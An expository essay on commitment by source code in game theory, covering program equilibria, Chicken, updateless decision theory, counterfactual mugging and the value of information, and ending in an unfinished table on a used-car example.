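# Commitment by source code and the loss of learning

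## What does it mean to commit by source code?

In game theory, an agent makes a commitment when it binds itself to a future action so that others can rely on it. Ordinary promises and threats are weak because others know that the agent will decide again later whether to carry them out. One way to solve this is a source-code commitment, in which the agent hands the decision to a computer program, lets the others read the program, and gives up the power to change it. The agent may be a person, a company, a government or an AI system. An agent bound in this way is called a committed agent, while one that can rewrite its program at any time is called a free agent. Economists and computer scientists have written about such programs since the 1980s, mainly because they allow cooperation between parties who have no other reason to trust each other. The drawback is that a committed agent must act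 on what it knew when it wrote the program, even if it has since learned better.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma, played by programs

The usual starting point is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or to defect without seeing the other's choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* traces it to an experiment of 1950, in which Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times in a row. The story about prisoners and their sentences came from Albert Tucker, who wanted to explain the game to an audience of psychologists. With the payoffs used here, the game looks like this (the first number in each cell goes to the player who chooses the row):

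| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, a player gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other player defects, a player gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Each player therefore does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Talking beforehand does not help, since a player who has promised to cooperate still does better by defecting.

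In a program game the players do not choose actions. Each hands in a program, a computer gives every program the text of the others, and the actions are whatever the programs put out. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, uses the example of two programmers who must decide whether to open their private disk space to public use. He calls a set of programs a program equilibrium if no player can gain by submitting a different program while the others keep theirs. For the Prisoner's Dilemma he proposes that both players submit the following, where P1 and P2 stand for the texts of the two programs:

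```
if P1 = P2 then cooperate
else defect
stop
```

The first line compares two files character by character, and the program cooperates if they match. This comparison doesn't require running the other program or predicting what it will do, so two such programs cannot get stuck analysing each other. The second line defects against any program whose text differs in any way, even one that would cooperate. The third line ends the run, and the program always reaches it because it has no loops.

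Suppose both players submit this text. The comparison succeeds, both programs cooperate, and each player earns 3. If one player submits any other program instead, the texts no longer match, so the opponent's program defects. The deviating player then earns 1 if the new program defects and 0 if it cooperates. Both are less than 3, so neither player gains by deviating alone, and the pair is an equilibrium. The game's actions and payoffs are the same as before, but each player's cooperation now visibly depends on the other's, which simply choosing "cooperate" cannot achieve.

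Tennenholtz also proved that, for games in general, program equilibria can sustain exactly those payoffs that some combination of strategies, possibly random ones, would produce and that give every player at least their threat point. A player's threat point is the best payoff the player can still get when all the others act to keep it low. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it is 1, because a player facing certain defection can do no better than defect too. The proof extends the copy-matching idea by having all players submit the same program, which lists what each player does if the programs match and how the others punish any player whose program differs.

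This includes much more than fair cooperation. In Filan's interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld, a game theorist, describes an equilibrium in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only 60 per cent of the time. With the payoffs above, the first player averages 1.8 and the second 3.8. The first player accepts this because any other program would trigger permanent defection and a payoff of at most 1. By the same arithmetic, the second player could cooperate as rarely as one time in three. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium. Readable programs make cooperation possible, but the players still have to settle on one of many equilibria.

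They also have to agree on the exact text, because an extra space in one program is enough to make both defect. Later programs therefore respond to what the other program does, however it is written. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies a program that searches, up to a fixed length, for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects if it finds none. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that two such programs will both find the proof and cooperate if the length limit is large enough, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) instead proposes a program that runs its opponent's program and copies its choice. Two programs that only did this would simulate each other forever, so each cooperates outright with some small probability and simulates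 otherwise. If that probability is 5 per cent, the chain of simulations ends after 19 steps on average. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) prefer simulation because a large neural network can be run even though it may be impossible to prove anything about its output.

### Three conditions

All these results assume that the other players can read the program, that the program will run as written and determine what the agent does, and that nobody can change it while the commitment lasts.

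If any of the three fails, cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma fails too. If the programs can't be read, they can't be compared, and the players are back in the ordinary game. If a player can submit the copy-matching program and then ignore its output, that player defects and gets 5 from an opponent who relied on the text. Tennenholtz remarks that the computer in his model works out the strategies and need not have the authority to carry them out, so something outside the model has to hold the players to the result. If a player can swap programs after the other has read the first one, that player is again tempted to defect for 5 instead of 3, and an opponent who expects the swap has no reason to cooperate.

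In Tennenholtz's model the third condition does no harm, because the players know the payoffs, the programs run once, and there is nothing to learn between submitting a program and seeing it act. Most commitments that people would want to make last longer. In the interview, Oesterheld gives the example of a charity that publishes the source code of the AI system it uses to divide its money among other charities. Suppose the charity also locks the code for ten years so that its partners can plan around it, and in the third year discovers that one of the projects it supports does harm. It can't stop the payments, because it gave up the power to change the code. Its partners had good reason to want it to give up that power, since a charity that meant to cheat them would also call its change of program a correction. The objection from lost learning is that a lock that prevents betrayal also prevents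 improvement.

AI systems may struggle to meet these conditions. *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* surveys how several powerful systems, none of them dominant, might make believable commitments to one another. Early writing on AI safety often imagined systems with compact, elegant designs that could inspect each other's code. Leskelä doubts that this fits machine learning, which produces large, opaque systems. Two systems from different training processes might understand each other less well than two humans do, who at least share an evolutionary history. Very capable systems might later rebuild themselves in a more readable form to win trust. Even then, anyone inspecting such a system would have to check that it had not secretly arranged something in its surroundings before the rebuilding, which takes a lot of work.

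The survey's latest references date from 2020, and the difficulty remains. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the prompts people write for language models could count as programs in a program game. A prompt is easy to read, but what the model does with it depends on a network that is not easy to read, so the first condition holds for only part of what determines the decision. Human institutions have a similar problem. Critch and colleagues point out that one company can read another's bylaws but cannot read the minds of the people who will apply them.

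If players cannot understand each other by reading source code, they may have other ways to establish trust. Leskelä considers an arbitrator, a far larger system that the players build together to inspect each of them and vouch for their intentions. It would require a lot of resources, and its size alone may not be enough. Humans have some 86 billion neurons each, yet after years of studying a worm with 302, they still cannot explain most of what it does. Trust might also pass through an intermediary. If A and B share many components, and B and C share a long history, then A and C can deal with each other through B. Reputation helps as long as players have future dealings to protect, but it is weakest when the stakes are highest, because a contest that could eliminate a player leaves its rivals with few such dealings to protect.

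A simple automatic device is the crudest mechanism, but it comes nearest to meeting all three conditions, since it is easy to understand, acts without further thought and may be hard to call back. Leskelä's example is the system that the Soviet Union presumably built during the Cold War to retaliate on the strength of sensor readings, with minimal human involvement. The Soviet leadership told outsiders little about it, which undermined the first condition. Such devices cope badly with events that their designers did not foresee, and Leskelä recalls that odd weather has brought nuclear powers close to launching by mistake. They also suit threats better than agreements, because a simple trigger can carry out a threat to destroy something, while a trade agreement between sophisticated parties may be too complicated to write into one. Cooper and colleagues mention a related but more flexible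 mechanism, the smart contract, which is a program that runs on a blockchain (a ledger shared among many computers).

Leskelä concludes that every mechanism in the survey has potentially serious drawbacks, though in different circumstances. So AI systems will probably meet the three conditions only partially, and better with some partners than others. This weakens the objection somewhat, because an imperfect commitment leaves some room for correction, but only to the extent that it also leaves room for cheating.

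### Chicken

In the Prisoner's Dilemma both players can gain from a commitment, but in the game of Chicken one player can use a commitment against the other. Two drivers head straight for each other, and each can swerve or dare (keep going). In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin give one driver, Alice, a payoff of 0 if only she dares, −1 if only she swerves, and −10 if both dare. Alice wants to do the opposite of what the other driver will do.

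In their version, the opponent moves first but can predict perfectly how Alice will respond. If Alice is free to choose, then once the opponent has dared, she can swerve and lose 1 or dare and lose 10, so she swerves. The opponent foresees this and dares, and Alice ends up with −1. Now suppose that a program that always dares controls her car, and that the opponent knows it. Daring would then mean a crash, so the opponent swerves, and Alice gets 0 because she can no longer make the sensible choice to swerve when the opponent dares.

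Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which the leader commits first and the follower sees the commitment and chooses the best response. It needs only one readable program, whereas the copy-matching equilibrium needs two. It also gives each driver a reason to commit before the other does, and so perhaps before having thought enough, a situation known as a commitment race. The arrangement depends on the threat of a crash, at −10, but the crash never happens against an opponent who sees the program and responds to it. Alice therefore loses nothing by committing, as long as she is right that the other driver is such an opponent.

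The two games call for different kinds of commitment. In Chicken, Alice can commit to an action, which is to dare whatever happens. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, committing to cooperate whatever happens would be useless, because the opponent would defect and the player would earn 0. The player has to commit instead to a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every observation it might make. The copy-matching program is a policy that assigns one action to a matching text and another to any other text. Alice's behaviour can also be written as a policy. The free Alice follows "dare if the opponent swerves, and swerve if the opponent dares", and the committed Alice follows "dare in both cases". These policies differ only in what she does after the opponent has dared, and the opponent's choice depends on that difference.

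An agent can go further and bind itself to a whole decision procedure, a method for working out what to do in cases that nobody has listed. Companies do something like this when they let a manager whose incentives differ from the owners' negotiate for them. In an example that Leskelä takes from the economic literature, the manager is responsible for keeping the firm in its market rather than for its profits, so rivals who threaten a price war can expect a fight. The owners have fixed who will choose the firm's moves and by what standard, but not the moves themselves. An AI system that kept its goals and its way of reasoning but took in new information would be making the same type of commitment. A decision procedure can respond to far more situations than a short list of actions can, but outsiders will usually find it harder to predict, which matters because a commitment works only through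 what they expect.

### Three senses of learning

Whether a committed agent can learn depends on what "learning" means, and it can mean at least three things. Suppose someone goes away for a month and leaves the house-sitter a note to water the plants if the soil is dry.

The house-sitter feels the soil, finds it dry and waters the plants. This is conditioning, which means acting on evidence that the program was written to take into account. The owner did not need to predict the weather, because the note gave instructions for both dry and wet soil. A program that nobody can change can condition as well as any other. The copy-matching program does so when it reads the opponent's text.

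Two weeks later the owner hears that one of the plants, a cactus, rots if anyone waters it every time its soil dries out, and telephones to change the note. Changing the program itself in response to experience is called rewriting. The house-sitter used the state of the soil to decide which entry of the rule to apply, whereas the news about the cactus shows that an entry is wrong. A committed agent gives up rewriting by definition. It may still find out that its program is mistaken, and may be able to identify the exact line that is wrong.

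The house-sitter then turns out to have brought a dog, and one of the plants is poisonous to dogs. The owner had never considered this possibility, which is different from having judged it unlikely. Awareness growth means coming to conceive of a possibility that one had not considered at all. Macé and colleagues give the example of a player who discovers halfway through a board game that it has a crucial rule. Awareness growth is harder to handle than ordinary evidence, even for a free agent. Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, observes that philosophers have a well-developed account of how to revise one's degrees of confidence on new evidence, but no satisfactory account of how to do so when one becomes aware of new possibilities. The standard account starts from a prior, the probabilities that an agent assigns before it has seen the evidence, and the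 prior doesn't include possibilities that the agent has never thought of.

Another problem for a committed agent is that its program still distinguishes only the cases its author knew about. Suppose it occurs to Alice, once the cars are moving, that the other car may have no driver. Her program checks only whether that car has swerved, and it dares either way.

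## What does a committed agent lose?

If the other car has no driver, it won't swerve, and Alice's program will drive her into a crash in which she loses 10. A driver who was still free to choose and noticed the empty seat would swerve and lose 1.

According to the objection from lost learning, every long commitment risks losing the benefit of later learning, because an agent writes its program when it knows least about the situations the program will have to handle. The agents that would have learned most, whether from experience or from thinking longer, have the most to lose. The loss also grows with the length of the commitment.

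In June 2012 a commenter on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, raised a related worry about agents that rewrite their own code to make it easier to inspect, so that other agents will trust them. The commenter asked what such an agent would lose, since not every algorithm has a more readable version. The commenter jokingly imagined an agent that turned itself into a regular expression (a pattern for searching text). It could then do only what regular expressions can do, which might not be enough in a complicated situation. The commenter thought it dangerous for an agent to limit its own cognitive abilities.

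A committed agent might therefore suffer in two ways. It can't change its program, and it may have had to choose a program less capable than itself. Either problem can occur without the other, since an unchangeable program can be very sophisticated and an uncommitted agent can run a simple program that it later replaces.

### Evidence that the program can read

Suppose a farm lets a program choose its crop each year. Action A, planting wheat, pays 10 in a dry year and 0 in a wet one. Action B, planting barley, pays 6 in both. Dry and wet years are equally likely.

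| | Dry year | Wet year |
|---|---|---|
| **A: wheat** | 10 | 0 |
| **B: barley** | 6 | 6 |

A program with no forecast should always plant barley and earn 6 points, because wheat averages only 5. If the program can read a forecast that is always right, it can plant wheat when the forecast is dry and barley when it is wet. It then averages 8 points, as much as a farmer who decides each spring. Choosing based on the forecast is called conditioning. The extra 2 points are the value of information, which is the gain in expected payoff from seeing the evidence before choosing.

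The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence of this kind never has negative value. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out the proof and the puzzle it answers. The philosopher A. J. Ayer had imagined someone betting on a horse that has one probability of winning given that the champion jockey will ride it, and another given that fact together with many others. Ayer was criticising a view of probability on which both figures are correct, each relative to its own evidence, and he asked why anyone should prefer the figure based on more evidence. Good answered that a person who uses more evidence can expect to make better choices.

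In his proof, an agent must choose one of several acts A<sub>j</sub> without knowing which of several hypotheses H<sub>i</sub> is true. Act j pays u<sub>ij</sub> if hypothesis i is true. Before choosing, the agent can make an observation, which will have one of the outcomes E<sub>k</sub>. The observation costs nothing and has no influence on which hypothesis is true. For each act and each outcome, define

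```
f(j,k) = sum over i of  P(H_i) × P(E_k given H_i) × u_ij
```

This is the part of act j's expected payoff that comes from the cases in which the agent observes E<sub>k</sub>. For the farm, the values are:

| | Forecast dry | Forecast wet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: wheat** | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| **B: barley** | 3 | 3 | 6 |

An agent that doesn't look has to take the same act in every column, so the best it can do is the largest row total, which is 6. An agent that looks can take the largest entry in each column, 5 and 3, and gets 8. In symbols, the proof compares these two quantities:

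```
looking first:   sum over k of  [ max over j of f(j,k) ]
choosing blind:  max over j of  [ sum over k of f(j,k) ]
```

The upper quantity can't be smaller than the lower one, because the largest entry in a column is at least as large as any fixed row's entry in that column. The two are equal only if a single act is best whatever the agent observes, in which case the observation doesn't improve its choice.

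Good's proof assumes that the agent is certain of what it has observed. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the result to agents whose evidence is uncertain, such as someone who reads the forecast in bad light and is only fairly sure the word is "dry". If the agent revises its probabilities by a rule the philosopher Richard Jeffrey devised for such cases, free evidence still can't lower its expected payoff.

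### Planning ahead and deciding later

Good compared an agent that looks with one that doesn't, but testing the objection requires comparing an agent that looks and then decides with one that settled beforehand what it would do after each possible observation. In the same table, a policy picks one entry from each column, and its expected payoff is the sum of those entries. The policy's author can choose each column's entry separately, so the best policy takes the largest entry in each column and is worth 8, exactly as much as looking and then deciding.

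Planning in advance and deciding after the observation also lead to the same acts. Once an agent has observed E<sub>k</sub>, the expected payoff of act j is f(j,k) divided by the probability of E<sub>k</sub>. The divisor is the same for every act in the column, so the act that looked best in advance still looks best afterwards. If there are several successive decisions, whoever writes the instructions can work backwards from the last one and repeat the argument at each step. Instructions fixed in advance can therefore do as well as an agent who reconsiders at each decision.

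This result holds for a single agent with perfect memory, unlimited computation and a prior that it still endorses. If one of these conditions fails, planning ahead and deciding later can lead to different outcomes, and sometimes planning ahead does better.

The argument requires the agent to be alone because it uses the same probabilities whichever policy the agent adopts. The weather doesn't depend on the farm's program, but in Chicken the other driver's choice depends on Alice's, which is why she did worse when she was free to decide afresh.

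The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz uses a variant of Newcomb's Problem to show that Good's theorem can fail for a similar reason. In the usual version, an agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open one that holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. In the variant, the agent may look into the closed box before choosing. Once the agent has looked, taking both boxes seems better whatever it saw. An agent that is sure it will decline to look and will take only the closed box believes the box is almost certainly full. By Good's formula, looking would then be worth nearly $1,001,000. But if the predictor had expected the agent to look and take both boxes, it would have left the closed box empty.

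Memory matters more obviously if the farm's program reads the forecast but loses it before planting, because it then earns 6 again. Forgetting can also set an agent against its own plan. Game theorists illustrate this with an absent-minded driver who can't tell two motorway exits apart or remember whether he has already passed one. Leaving at the first exit gives him 0, leaving at the second gives him 4, and driving past both gives him 1. If he plans to leave, he will leave at the first exit, so the best plan (setting aside plans that involve tossing a coin) is to drive past both. When he reaches an exit, however, he thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second, so leaving seems to give him 2 on average. If he acts on this, he leaves at the first exit and gets 0, when he would have got 1 if he had been unable to change his mind.

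The free agent has a clear advantage in computation, because it has to work out what to do only in the situations that arise, while the author of a full policy must do so for every situation that could. If the farm received twenty yes-or-no reports before planting, there would be 1,048,576 possible combinations of reports, each needing its own entry. The author can avoid this by writing the calculation into the program instead of the results. The program then waits for the reports, calculates the expected payoff of each act given that combination, and takes the best one. This restores the equivalence as long as the author knows how to do the calculation and the program has time to finish it.

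The condition about the prior is harder to satisfy. Good's theorem guarantees only a higher expected payoff, calculated from the agent's own probabilities. The difference between expected and actual gains already appears in the work of Janina Hosiasson, a Polish logician whose 1931 paper anticipated Good's argument. According to Torsell, she made two arguments about someone placing a series of bets. In one, she assumed that the bettor's probabilities match the real frequencies of the events, and concluded that a bettor with more evidence will actually gain at least as much as one with less. In the other, she avoided strong assumptions about the frequencies and concluded only that the bettor's expected gains will be at least as high.

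Suppose the farm's forecasts come out dry or wet at random. The program still plants wheat whenever the forecast is dry, so it averages 5 in those years and 6 in the others, or 5.5 overall. It would earn more by always planting barley. When the program was written, it was the best possible under a prior that the forecast was always right. A farmer who has watched the forecasts fail no longer accepts that prior and, if free to change the plan, would switch to barley.

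### A state that nobody listed

Both results also assume that the list of hypotheses is complete. Suppose there is a third kind of year, in which a soil disease ruins any grain. Wheat and barley would both pay −20. Renting the field to a neighbour for grazing would pay 4, but nobody had thought of the disease, so nobody wrote this action into the program.

Suppose also that a nearby mill pays the farm 2 points a year, whatever the harvest, for binding itself to plant grain as the program directs. If the disease has probability p, and dry and wet years remain equally likely otherwise, the expected payoffs are:

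```
committed:  8 × (1 − p) − 20 × p + 2
free:       8 × (1 − p) +  4 × p
```

The committed farm does better by 2 − 24p, so the commitment pays only if the disease is less likely than 1 in 12.

| Probability of the disease | Free farm | Committed farm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 10 |
| 1 in 20 | 7.8 | 8.6 |
| 1 in 12 | 7.67 | 7.67 |
| 1 in 5 | 7.2 | 4.4 |

The limit is the benefit of being bound, 2, divided by the difference between what the free and the committed farm would earn in a disease year, 24. If a milder disease reduced this difference to 4, the commitment would be worthwhile up to a disease probability of 1 in 2. The limit also depends on how well the free farmer learns, because an agent that learns badly gives up less by committing itself. The figure of 24 is based on the assumption that a free farmer always recognises the disease in time and thinks of grazing. If this happened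 in only half of the disease years, the average difference would be 12 and the limit would rise to 1 in 6.

The farmer can't do this calculation before signing, because it requires a probability for something that has never occurred to him. At best he can estimate how often surprises happen in general. If three of the last 36 years brought something that no farmer in the district had planned for, he might put the chance of a surprise in any given year at 1 in 12. He still wouldn't know how much the next one will cost, or whether a free farmer could do anything about it.

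### Which losses could better programming remove?

Programming errors are the easiest case in principle, because the author could have avoided them with what he knew at the time. If he accidentally swaps the two crops, the program plants barley before dry years and wheat before wet ones, and earns 3 instead of 8. Careful testing would find this mistake. Larger programs are harder to test, and owners of unchangeable programs on blockchains have discovered serious errors only after releasing them.

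An error is also worse in a program that others can read. The LessWrong commenter worried that other agents might exploit a flaw in the routine an agent uses to cooperate with them, and that they might have hidden helpers searching for such flaws even if their own cooperation routines looked harmless. An agent committed to its published code can't repair a flaw once someone exploits it, as a free agent could.

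Better programming can also recover most of what an agent loses by committing before it has done all its calculations, since the program can do them when they are needed. It can't easily recover losses that depend on methods nobody has invented yet. The programmer might let the program look for better methods itself, but the agent's partners would then find it harder to tell what they were relying on.

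Programming can correct for a mistaken prior only up to a point. The farmer could have allowed a 10 per cent chance that the forecasts are random. A single wrong forecast would then show that they are not always right, and the program would treat them as worthless and plant barley from then on. If he had given random forecasts no chance, no number of wrong forecasts would have changed anything, because conditioning can't raise a probability of zero. Even the improved program goes wrong if the forecasts are right nine times out of ten, a possibility the farmer left out. After the first mistake it would plant barley every year for 6 points, although following the forecasts would still bring in 7.5.

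He could add more possibilities, but he would still have to decide how likely each one is, and he may later regret those judgements too. Statisticians have discussed this problem using the example of extrasensory perception. Someone might decide in advance that no experiment would persuade them it exists, not even a result with a one in ten billion chance of arising by luck. If they then saw such a result, they might start to doubt their earlier judgement instead of calling it a coincidence. Ideally, one would think through such cases beforehand and choose a prior one could stand by whatever happened, but this may be very difficult in practice, and a committed agent has only one chance to get it right.

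Better programming of this kind can't cover possibilities that nobody has thought of. A more imaginative author would have thought of the soil disease, but would have missed something else. The author can add a general instruction for inputs that the program doesn't recognise, but this would not help the farm. Its program reads only weather forecasts, which look the same as ever in a year of disease. A free agent doesn't foresee such possibilities either, but it can act on one once it has thought of it.

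### The cost of being readable

The commenter's joke about regular expressions has a precise meaning. A regular expression, in the strict mathematical sense, is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed number of internal states as it reads its input and has no other memory. No such machine can check whether every bracket in a text has a partner if the brackets can be nested to any depth, because deep enough nesting requires counting higher than its number of states. Levínský, Neyman and Zelený describe finite automata as one of two common models of players with limited complexity in repeated games. In the other, players act only on a fixed number of recent signals and don't know exactly how far the game has gone. Partners can check these simple players more easily, but the players can't distinguish as many situations.

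Suppose the mill cannot check how the farm's program uses forecasts and will pay only for a program that always plants barley. The program then earns 6, plus 2 from the mill. A free farm that uses the forecast also earns 8, so the commitment gains nothing even if no disease ever comes. The programmer knows how to write the better program, but the farm loses because the mill cannot verify it. Better programming helps only if it makes that program easier to check.

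Agents with little computing power have to rely on crude checks when they read each other's source code. Filan recalls a tournament in which programs played the Prisoner's Dilemma and could read each other's source code. Many entrants wrote programs that cooperated only with programs containing a particular string, which was supposed to mean "I will cooperate with you". A program could contain the string and defect anyway, and Filan doubts that the check makes sense if one thinks hard about it. Still, he thinks simple tricks like this can be better than nothing when there isn't enough computation for a proper analysis.

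However, partners may not need to read everything. In *Observable Strategies*, Wärneryd (2009) argues that it is logically impossible for players to observe each other's strategies completely before they act. Suppose each player has ten strategies, and each strategy is a choice of whether to cooperate or defect against each of the opponent's ten. There are 1,024 ways to make those choices, so ten strategies can't cover them all, and adding more strategies widens the gap. Program games avoid the contradiction because programs can express only some of the possible responses.

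Wärneryd then considers players who can see only the broad class of their opponent's strategy. For any two-player game with finitely many actions, he shows how to add such partial observation so that the equilibria include payoffs as close as one likes to any that Tennenholtz obtained with fully readable programs. So in principle it can be enough for the mill to know that the farm's program is of a kind that always plants grain, without understanding how it chooses between wheat and barley.

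The replies to the commenter in 2012 supported the same conclusion. To coordinate with others, an agent needs to fix only the actions they rely on, perhaps only for a time. It could write a separate, transparent routine for cooperation and leave the rest of its code alone. The commenter compared this to signing a contract that a powerful government enforces.

The commenter had also asked how an agent could know which methods others would use to read its code, since making itself readable to one partner might make it unreadable to another. One answer was that the agent could avoid actively obscuring its code. This takes little effort, but it leaves most of the work of interpreting the code to the reader.

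A separate routine must also be the part of the program that makes the decision. A partner who understands the routine must still check that nothing else in the program can override it or feed it false information. For the farm, this means checking the few lines that pass the program's choice to whoever does the planting. If an agent's abilities are spread through a large and opaque program, the partner may have to examine almost all of it, which the separate routine was meant to make unnecessary.

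## When is it better not to learn?

By Good's theorem, free evidence can't lower the expected payoff of an agent acting alone. But if others can predict the agent, they may respond to what it would do with the evidence. The agent can then earn more if it can't act on what it learns. The simplest example is a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging.

### Counterfactual mugging

A stranger tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the stranger asks the agent for $100 and offers nothing in return. If it lands tails, the stranger predicts whether the agent would have paid on heads and, if so, gives it $1,000. The agent knows the rules, the stranger is honest and predicts perfectly, and the two will never meet again.

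Suppose the coin has landed heads. A free agent keeps its $100, since nothing it does now can turn the coin over. The stranger can foresee this, so the same agent would have got nothing on tails. An agent whose program always pays loses $100 in one case and gains $1,000 in the other. Before the toss, their expected gains are:

```
bound to pay:    0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 1,000 = 450
free to choose:  0.5 × 0      + 0.5 × 0     = 0
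```

The $450 difference comes entirely from being unable to respond to seeing the coin. A free agent that had to answer the stranger before looking would also agree to pay.

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) presented the problem on LessWrong with a prize of $10,000, which makes the expected gain $4,950. The smaller prize comes from Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024). Nesov pointed out that someone who knew of the deal in advance could sign a contract to forfeit $1,000 if they refused to pay. In his story the stranger appears only after the toss, and readers disagreed about whether an agent that had never bound itself should pay anyway. Some saw no reason to hand over money for nothing. Others argued that if the coin had landed the other way and the stranger had withheld the prize because it foresaw a refusal, the agent would wish it were the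 kind that pays.

This dispute matters less for source-code commitments, which an agent makes beforehand. As Soto notes, the two best-known theories of rational choice, causal and evidential decision theory, both recommend binding oneself before the toss. Both also recommend keeping the money once the coin has landed heads.

In a symmetrical version, the stranger asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and then hands over $1,000 if the agent would have paid had it landed the other way. An agent that decides after seeing the coin will refuse, because paying can't affect whether it gets the $1,000. It therefore gets nothing, while an agent bound to pay always ends up with $900.

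These gains depend on how well the stranger predicts. In the original game, if the prediction is right with probability a, an agent bound to pay expects 500a − 50 dollars and one bound to refuse expects 500(1 − a). Being bound to pay is better only if a is above 55 per cent. A larger prize moves this threshold closer to 50 per cent.

They also depend on whom the agent expects to meet. A commenter on Nesov's post imagined a second stranger, who asks for nothing and rewards only agents that would have refused the first. Suppose this reward is also $1,000, and the agent meets the second stranger with probability p and the first otherwise. An agent bound to pay then expects $450(1 − p), and one bound to refuse expects $1,000p. Another commenter calculated that committing to pay is better only if p is below 9/29, or about 31 per cent. An agent that commits in advance has to estimate p before it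 meets either stranger.

### Updateless agents

Five months after Nesov's post, Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, proposed a general method of making decisions under which an agent pays the stranger without any contract. He asks the reader to imagine being a decision program, S, that can read its own source code and receives all its memories and sensory data as input. For each output it could return, S considers what would happen if every copy of S in the world, and anything else that always gives the same answers as S, returned that output.

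Dai writes counterfactual mugging as a few lines of code that involve the agent's program, S, in both branches of a coin toss. In one branch, the world runs S to see whether it hands over the money. In the other, the stranger's prediction depends on what S would have done. Returning "give $100" costs $100 in the first branch and earns the prize in the second. S pays because it weighs the branches by their probabilities before the toss, and it still counts the winning branch after the coin has landed the other way.

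People later called this approach updateless decision theory. An updateless agent follows the policy that looks best from its prior, even after it receives evidence. It behaves as if it had committed to that policy at the start, but nothing outside the agent has to enforce the commitment. An ordinary, "updateful" agent first revises its probabilities and then picks the act that looks best.

An updateless agent can still use evidence. In another of Dai's examples, someone draws balls one by one from an urn that contains five red and five white ones, and before each draw S states the probability that the next ball will be red. Its score rewards accurate probabilities. The policy with the best average score over all possible orders of draws is to state the share of red balls among those that remain. S therefore says 1/2 at first, 4/9 after one red ball and 3/8 after two. Ordinary updating gives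 the same numbers, because the draws don't depend on S's policy. The two kinds of agent behave differently when something in the world does react to the policy, as the stranger does.

### Thinking is learning too

Soto also describes a version in which the trillionth digit of pi replaces the coin. The stranger asks for $100 if the digit is even. If it is odd, the stranger pays $1,000, provided the agent would have paid on an even digit. To rule out a trick, the stranger could let the agent name a random number before it hears about the game, then use the digit in that position.

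An agent that hasn't calculated the digit thinks even and odd equally likely, so binding itself to pay is again worth $450. Once it calculates that the digit is even, it sees only a request for $100. It has lost the advantage just by thinking, without being shown anything. The coin's result was open until the toss, but the digit was always even, so the agent can bind itself on favourable terms only before it does the calculation.

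This complicates one remedy for lost learning, which was to let the program calculate things when it needs them. In the pi game, a program that calculates the digit before deciding whether to pay earns nothing, because the stranger can foresee that it will refuse.

### Learning against strategic advantage

Yet the agent may have good reasons to know the digit, or to learn the mathematics needed to find it. Soto argues that this conflict is general. For each fact an agent might learn, it can choose whether to let its later actions depend on that fact. If it does, it can make better decisions whenever the fact is useful, but others can exploit the dependence, as the other driver does in Chicken when Alice is free to swerve.

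An agent can fix its whole course of action now, reconsider everything at each step, or take one of many intermediate approaches, responding to some kinds of information and ignoring others. Soto sees no simple rule for deciding which kinds to ignore, because the right choice depends on what other agents will do, and different priors give different answers.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, replied to Soto that updateless agents don't have to avoid information. He described learning as reacting to news in the way one's past self would have wanted. An agent that does this can learn the digit and still pay the $100. Soto accepted that he had caricatured updateless agents by calling them scared of information, and said that the trade-off is about how much an agent's actions depend on what it knows. This makes the problem less strange but doesn't remove it, because the past self still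 has to decide which facts should matter and may know too little to decide well.

An agent that learns everything and then decides which information to use can lose the advantage of not learning. Suppose the agent calculates the digit, finds that it is even, and considers whether to ignore this when the stranger comes. Ignoring it would cost $100 and bring in nothing, so the agent decides to use it. According to Soto, this happens because the procedure for choosing which information to use has already taken in all the information. If the agent shields the procedure from what it has learned, the choice rests on the prior again, and the agent is updateless on that question.

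Soto allows an exception when the agent can foresee how it will use the information. Suppose it knows that the digit will be useful only if a quiz show host asks about it. It can then commit to calculating the digit when the host asks, answering, and immediately forgetting it. If instead it knows that its ignorance is strategically useful only in this game with the stranger, it can commit to paying the stranger and use the digit freely everywhere else. Either way the agent gets the benefits of both knowledge and ignorance. This works like the separate routine for cooperation described earlier, which fixes only what partners rely on. The weakness of this approach is awareness growth, because agents usually don't know which situations they will face, or even which facts they could learn.

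### Information that harms the person who has it

Economists have found similar effects without perfect predictors or strange coin tosses. Suppose a used car is equally likely to be sound or faulty. A sound one is worth $3,000 to the buyer and $2,400 to the seller, while a faulty one is worth $1,000 to the buyer and $400 to the seller. If neither can tell which it is, the car is worth $2,000 on average to the buyer and $1,400 to the seller. They agree on $1,700, halfway between, and each gains $300 on average.

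Now suppose the buyer knows that the seller has had the car inspected, but doesn't know the result. The seller won't sell a sound car for less than $2,400. The buyer won't pay that much, because at that price the seller would also sell a faulty car, so the average value to the buyer would still be only $2,000. Sound cars therefore stay unsold. Faulty ones sell for $700, which gives each side a gain of $300, but only half the cars are faulty, so the seller's average gain falls to $150.

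If the seller had learned the result in secret, the buyer would still have offered $1,700. The seller would have accepted only if the car was faulty, and so would have gained $1,300 half the time.

| The seller's position | Seller's average gain |
|---|---|
| Doesn't know the car's condition | $300 |
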